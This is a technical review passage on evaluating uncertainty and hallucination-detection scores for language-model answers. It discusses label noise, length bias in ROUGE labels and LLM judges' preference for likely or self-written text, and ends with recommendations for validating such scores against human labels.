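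CCP needs token probabilities, which many services don't provide. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that need only text. The simplest method samples several new answers to the same request and averages the probability that each one entails the claim. This method did as well as or better than more complicated ones. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

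### TruthTorchLM's results on biographies

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with more than 30 truth scores. The library can apply a score designed for short answers to a long answer by turning each claim into a question and scoring the model's answer to it. The table compares four scores on trivia questions and on claims from biographies. LARS is a trained score that uses token probabilities.

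| Score | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, biographies | GPT-4o mini, trivia | GPT-4o mini, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.681 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.772 | 0.658 |
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.640 |

All four did worse on biographies than on trivia. LARS, the best of the four on trivia, dropped the most. On biographies, stated confidence had the highest AUROC of any score in the study. Across all the methods tested with Llama, AUROCs ran from 0.52 to 0.86 on trivia but only from 0.64 to 0.70 on biographies.

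Claims in biographies may be harder to score, but some of the narrowing could also come from the labels, which were produced by SAFE rather than by people. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found in a simulation that labelling errors shrink the gap between the best methods and random scoring. The results therefore measure how well each score predicts SAFE's verdicts, and a small lead is a poor reason to prefer one score over another.

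### Where human raters disagree

Human labels are also imperfect. Min and colleagues examined the claims on which FActScore's fact-checkers disagreed. About 21% of the disagreements were plain mistakes, but roughly 70% concerned claims open to debate. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, but the metal detector he is known for already existed and he only commercialised it. Conflicting sources caused about 5% of the disagreements. For example, Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

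Missing evidence is a bigger problem outside biographies. VeriScore's raters found support for 55% of the 320 claims, found a contradiction for only 3%, and judged the other 42% inconclusive. Song and colleagues read the full web pages behind the search results for 15 of the inconclusive claims, which confirmed one of them. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 produced only one weak contradiction.

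A study's result can depend on how it treats claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. VeriScore counts them as unsupported, which gives a score of 55% on this set. If only contradicted claims counted as false, the same evidence would give 97%.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule close to the second one to AI answers about the news. Its experts mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark ambiguous claims true. Even so, their Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) was only 0.39 on about 300 claims. Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the rule, such as whether the evidence was enough to say that "most states" openly hold a certain view of the UN Security Council.

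Senior fact-checkers settled the disputed labels, and an AI judge with web search reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 against the final labels. The judge was too strict, and its reported scores imply that it rejected roughly a quarter of the claims the experts had accepted. But when the researchers used it to compare four leading models, it rejected at most 4.3% of any model's claims on average, so the test claims were probably much harder than ordinary ones.

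A senior fact-checker also reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rated false and the experts had rated true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For instance, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. But under the study's rules, raters had to mark ambiguous claims true, so the 60% overstates how often the judge was right.

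## Biases shared by the score and its labels

Researchers usually test likelihood scores against automatic labels, such as a judge model's verdicts or ROUGE with a cut-off. The resulting AUROC depends on how well the score separates true answers from false ones and on which answers the labels get wrong. Labelling errors that are unrelated to the score make every method look weaker. If something such as answer length affects both the errors and the score, a useless score can look strong, or a good score can look weak.

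### How label errors change an AUROC

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out both cases. Let *A* be a score's AUROC against the truth, *a* the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and *b* the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. Errors are independent of the score if a correct answer is equally likely to get the wrong label whatever its score, and the same holds for incorrect answers. In that case, their formula for the measured AUROC, *Â*, simplifies to

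$$\hat{A} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a + b - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Both move towards 0.5, but their order stays the same whenever *a* and *b* add up to more than 1. Santilli and colleagues call this estimate "noisy but unbiased", which is true of the ranking but not of the AUROC values.

Errors that depend on the score can change the ranking too. Suppose a model gives four short answers and four long ones, and two of each are correct. A labelling program marks the two long correct answers as incorrect. One score favours short answers, while another separates true from false perfectly.

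| Answers | Really correct? | Label | Score that favours short answers | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 short | Yes | Correct | High | High |
| 2 short | No | Incorrect | High | Low |
| 2 long | Yes | Incorrect | Low | High |
| 2 long | No | Incorrect | Low | Low |

Against the truth, the first score, which favours short answers, has an AUROC of 0.5, and the second, which is perfect, has an AUROC of 1. Against the labels, both have an AUROC of 0.83. The first score ranks the two answers labelled correct above all four long answers and ties them with the two short wrong ones. With each tie counted as half, it gets credit for 10 of the 12 possible pairs. The second score also gets 10, because it ranks the same two answers above the four wrong ones and ties them with the two mislabelled ones. If the program had instead mislabelled one short and one long correct answer, the AUROC against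 the labels would have been 0.5 for the first score and still 0.83 for the second.

Length is only one possible shared cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could be another, since they lower an answer's likelihood and reduce its overlap with the reference. Bias can also make a score look worse than it is, if correct answers that score highly tend to be labelled wrong.

### ROUGE and judges compared with people

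Santilli and colleagues tested which automatic labels people agree with, using 450 random questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SimpleQA. Qwen2.5 7B answered each in a complete sentence, and four people marked whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The table gives the range of kappas between each automatic label and the four raters. AlignScore is a small model trained to check whether one text supports another, and the judge is Qwen2.5 72B.

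| Label | Kappa with each rater |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, cut-off 0.5 | 0 |
| BERTScore, cut-off 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L recall, whole reference present | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.82–0.87 |
| Prompted judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 |

AlignScore and the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L did badly because its F1 penalises every extra word. With a two-word reference, an answer longer than six words cannot reach 0.5, and one longer than eleven cannot reach 0.3. As a result, many correct sentences fail. At a cut-off of 0.5, which several studies of uncertainty have used, ROUGE-L gave almost every answer the same label.

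Lowering the cut-off doesn't reliably fix this. A cut-off of 0.1 gave kappas of 0.41 to 0.47 on TriviaQA but only 0.10 to 0.13 on SimpleQA. A cut-off of 0.3 gave 0.38 to 0.48 on SimpleQA but only 0.07 to 0.09 on TriviaQA. ROUGE-L recall agreed with people much better because it has no length penalty.

These kappas measure agreement about the reference, not the facts, because raters were told to ignore their own knowledge and not to look anything up. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the answers. People agreed closely with the judge, so any bias towards its own family must have been small here, but a study of one model's answers is limited evidence about others.

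Poor labels distort an evaluation most when both the labels and the score depend on answer length. In the wider benchmark, which covered four models and four datasets, an answer's total probability had a rank correlation of −0.9 with its length. ROUGE-L labels had correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 with length, depending on the cut-off, while the judge's labels had almost none. Favouring short answers therefore raises total probability's measured performance under ROUGE. Answer length alone, used as a score, was competitive with purpose-built methods under most word-overlap and similarity labels but came last under AlignScore and the judge.

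A detector can also learn the length bias from its training labels. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L labels and another on the judge's labels. The first probe's scores had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while the second's had none. Testing the first probe against more ROUGE-L labels would reward it for this bias.

### Perplexity under ROUGE and under a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) measured how much the choice of label changes the kind of results that papers report. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The researchers labelled each answer twice, first with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and then with GPT-4o mini, which saw the reference answers. The table gives AUROCs for prompts without worked examples. EigenScore measures how much a model's internal activations vary between sampled answers.

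| Score | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Judge | Mistral, average: ROUGE | Judge | Llama, average: ROUGE | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

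On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure instead of the starting one. Neither percentage accounts for guessing, which scores 0.5. Perplexity's margin over guessing shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

The effect was not universal, since perplexity's average for Llama rose slightly under the judge. ROUGE often rejected correct answers, which partly explains the effect. It accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE rejected at least four in five of the answers the judge accepted. For Llama the figures were 24.2% and 43.2%. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, Llama's figures were almost equal (28.1% and 29.2%), and perplexity had almost the same average AUROC under both sets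 of labels (0.783 and 0.784). ROUGE is therefore much less harmful when a model answers in the same form as the references.

Changing the labels doesn't always reorder the methods. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) tested six scores on short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, first with word-overlap labels and then with labels from a Llama 3.1 70B judge. The best score, based on the likelihood of a single answer, fell from an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.726. The other five fell by about 0.08 to 0.09, and the top two kept their ranks. However, label errors that are independent of the scores can only move an AUROC towards 0.5. If the judge's labels were more accurate, the higher figures with word-overlap labels must partly reflect errors that favoured all six scores. With full-sentence answers, the best score reached only 0.649 on the judge's labels.

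Janiak and colleagues also had three people check 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The judge's kappa with the human verdict was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14, compared with 0.80 among the three people. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures are not typical of either method. The precision and recall they report imply that such answers made up between about 38% and 65% of the sample. Santilli and colleagues' random sample is a better guide to ordinary agreement, although ROUGE's kappa there was also low, at about 0.2 with the same cut-off.

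### Length alone as a score

With ROUGE labels, counting the tokens in Mistral's answers beat perplexity, semantic entropy and EigenScore on average, with an AUROC of 0.908. Most of that success came from the labels, since the AUROC fell to 0.644 with the judge's labels. That was still above chance and above perplexity's 0.570, because the answers the judge labelled wrong also tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models add context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one early mistake leads to others.

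A score that tracks length can therefore contain information about truth. But anyone can get that information by counting words, so a likelihood score is useful only if it adds information beyond length. When the prompt included worked examples and the judge supplied the labels, the best length measure for Llama was the standard deviation of length across ten sampled answers, with an average AUROC of 0.751. Perplexity scored 0.784 and semantic entropy 0.773. For Mistral, the average length of the ten answers scored 0.713, semantic entropy 0.732 and perplexity only 0.635. These results support the paper's claim that simple length measures rival complex detectors, though semantic entropy scored slightly higher than length for both models.

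Repeating an answer can change its ROUGE label without changing its claim. Suppose the reference is one word and a three-word answer contains it. The F1 is 2/4, or 0.5, which passes the cut-off of 0.3. Writing the same answer twice reduces the F1 to 2/7, or 0.29, so the label changes to incorrect. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, the detector's measured AUROC rose, although it had become no better at finding factual errors. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.843 to 0.919.

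The test's starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's in the main results, but its starting value for SQuAD is 0.842, compared with 0.516 in the main results. No AUROC in the detailed results is below 0.5, even for scores that barely work, which suggests that the researchers chose each score's direction to suit the labels. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with length for Mistral. Some of its high AUROC under ROUGE may therefore come from counting low perplexity as a sign of error, the opposite of its normal use.

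### Judges that favour likely text

Replacing ROUGE with a language model as the judge removes most of the length problem, but the judge may favour text to which it assigns a high likelihood. If it does, and the model being tested assigns similar likelihoods, the judge will tend to accept false answers that have a high likelihood and reject true ones that have a low likelihood. These mistakes make likelihood look like a better guide to truth than it is.

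Suppose half of 100 true answers and half of 100 false answers have a high likelihood, so likelihood carries no information about truth. A judge accepts 90% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones when the likelihood is high, but 80% and 10% when it is low. Overall, the judge is right 82.5% of the time. Among the answers it labels true, 57% have a high likelihood, compared with 42% of those it labels false. Measured against these labels, likelihood appears to have an AUROC of about 0.575 instead of its true value of 0.5.

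*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) directly measures language-model judges' preference for likely text. The judges rated sentences written from structured data and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. The researchers put the human and judge scores on the same scale, subtracted the human score for each text from the judge's, and calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-likelihood. A correlation of zero means no bias, and a positive correlation means that the judge overrates likely text.

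The overall bias on sentences written from data was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. For the "correctness" rating, which measured faithfulness to the input data, it was 0.36 and 0.21. GPT-3.5 didn't return likelihoods, so Llama supplied them for both judges. GPT-3.5 was therefore more biased than Llama towards text that Llama rated as likely. Using a judge from another model family may not remove the bias.

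In one example, people gave "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", which ranked 541st among 568 texts by likelihood, 85 out of 100, while the judge gave it 2.46 out of 5. Ohi and colleagues then replaced the random examples in the judge's prompt with texts on which the judge had been most biased, along with their human scores, and the judge's score rose to 4.32. Across the test set, the change removed nearly all of Llama's bias on correctness but reduced GPT-3.5's only from 0.36 to 0.32.

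Other studies found the same preference in ratings of general quality. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that language-model judges favoured summaries with lower perplexity. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two chatbots. Most of the judges they tested favoured the reply with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, and the preference was similar whether or not the judge had written the reply.

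This could explain why judges tend to prefer their own writing, which usually has a low perplexity for them. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test the perplexity explanation on GPT-4 itself because they had no access to its token probabilities. They also found that its bias was often about style. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first said that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, and as a judge it preferred that reply to a plain list, though neither reply was false.

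Models may also favour their own text because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries also strengthened their preference for them. The researchers didn't separate the effect of recognition from that of likelihood, and their judges rated the overall quality of summaries, so the study doesn't show how much either affects judgements of factual accuracy.

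### Self-preference on factual questions

Questions with answer keys provide better evidence about facts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer 73% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Most self-preference in the largest models was still justified, because their own answers were more often right.

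The 73% overstates favouritism, because a model that judges a wrong answer to be correct will probably prefer it whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across all tasks, this control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The remainder was statistically significant for seven of 11 models on MMLU, and was 9 to 12 points for the three models tested on TruthfulQA.

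The MMLU result is stronger than the TruthfulQA result because its labels come from an answer key. The TruthfulQA labels were majority votes by three other models, taken from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Roytburg and colleagues also got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge therefore seems to respond to something besides the answer, such as a reply's wording or argument. Likelihood is a plausible candidate, but Roytburg and colleagues didn't measure it.

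*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measured perplexity on pairs of answers in different languages, including some pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Differences in log-perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge also favoured English over Chinese answers even when the difference in perplexity was the same. Perplexity was therefore only one influence on its verdicts, and this correlation can't show whether perplexity caused any of the wrong ones.

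These studies have shown a bias towards likely text in judgements of general quality and faithfulness to input data, and a smaller bias towards a judge's own answers on factual questions. They have not shown that when a judge marks facts against a reference answer, its mistakes favour likely answers. That task leaves less room for bias because the judge only compares two short texts, but even a low error rate could have a noticeable effect. Suppose half of a large set of answers are true and a judge mislabels 5% of each group. If it accepts the false answers with the highest likelihood and rejects the true ones with the lowest, a likelihood score unrelated to truth gets an AUROC of about 0.595 instead of 0.5. This is the worst case, but many published differences between methods are much smaller than 0.095.

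### How to validate a likelihood score

Most importantly, people should label a random sample of the answers on which the score will be used. A sample of disputed answers helps researchers study how labels fail, but they must reweight it to estimate the typical rate of agreement. To measure factuality, raters need to look up the facts, not just compare answers with references. They shouldn't see the score or the automatic label, and at least two people should label some of the same answers so that readers know how far to trust the human labels.

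Researchers can use the human labels to test for shared bias directly. They can compare the average likelihood of answers the judge accepted with that of answers it rejected, separately for the answers people marked correct and those they marked incorrect. If the judge's errors are independent of the score, the two averages should be about equal within each group. This test needs a fairly large sample. A judge that is wrong on 8% of 450 answers makes only 36 errors, so a small bias could easily go unnoticed.

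Researchers can also calculate the score's AUROC on the human labels alone, which avoids the judge's bias but gives a less precise estimate. With 450 answers, half of them correct, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.025. A lead of 0.01 over another method is then very weak evidence of a real difference, even if the same comparison looks decisive on thousands of automatic labels.

Every comparison should include length alone as a score. If likelihood does better than length, comparing true and false answers of similar length shows whether likelihood still separates them. The same test works for other suspected causes, such as how common an answer's words are.

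If a judge supplies the remaining labels, it should not be the model whose likelihoods are being tested. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model in both roles could inflate the result, and they recommend checking any judge against people before using it on a new task. Adding a second judge from another family is useful, but it is a poor substitute for human labels because models trained on similar text can share a preference. *Beyond the Surface* found that a judge's response style and post-training data both affect its self-preference. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict may help, as Chen and colleagues found. However, Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they applied their control, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models.

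Researchers should fix the labelling method, its cut-off and the direction of each score before they see the results. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, showed that someone who picks the labelling method afterwards can get a favoured score into the top three more often. Researchers should also decide in advance how to count refusals, and report results with and without them. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and Llama declined 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when its prompt included worked examples.
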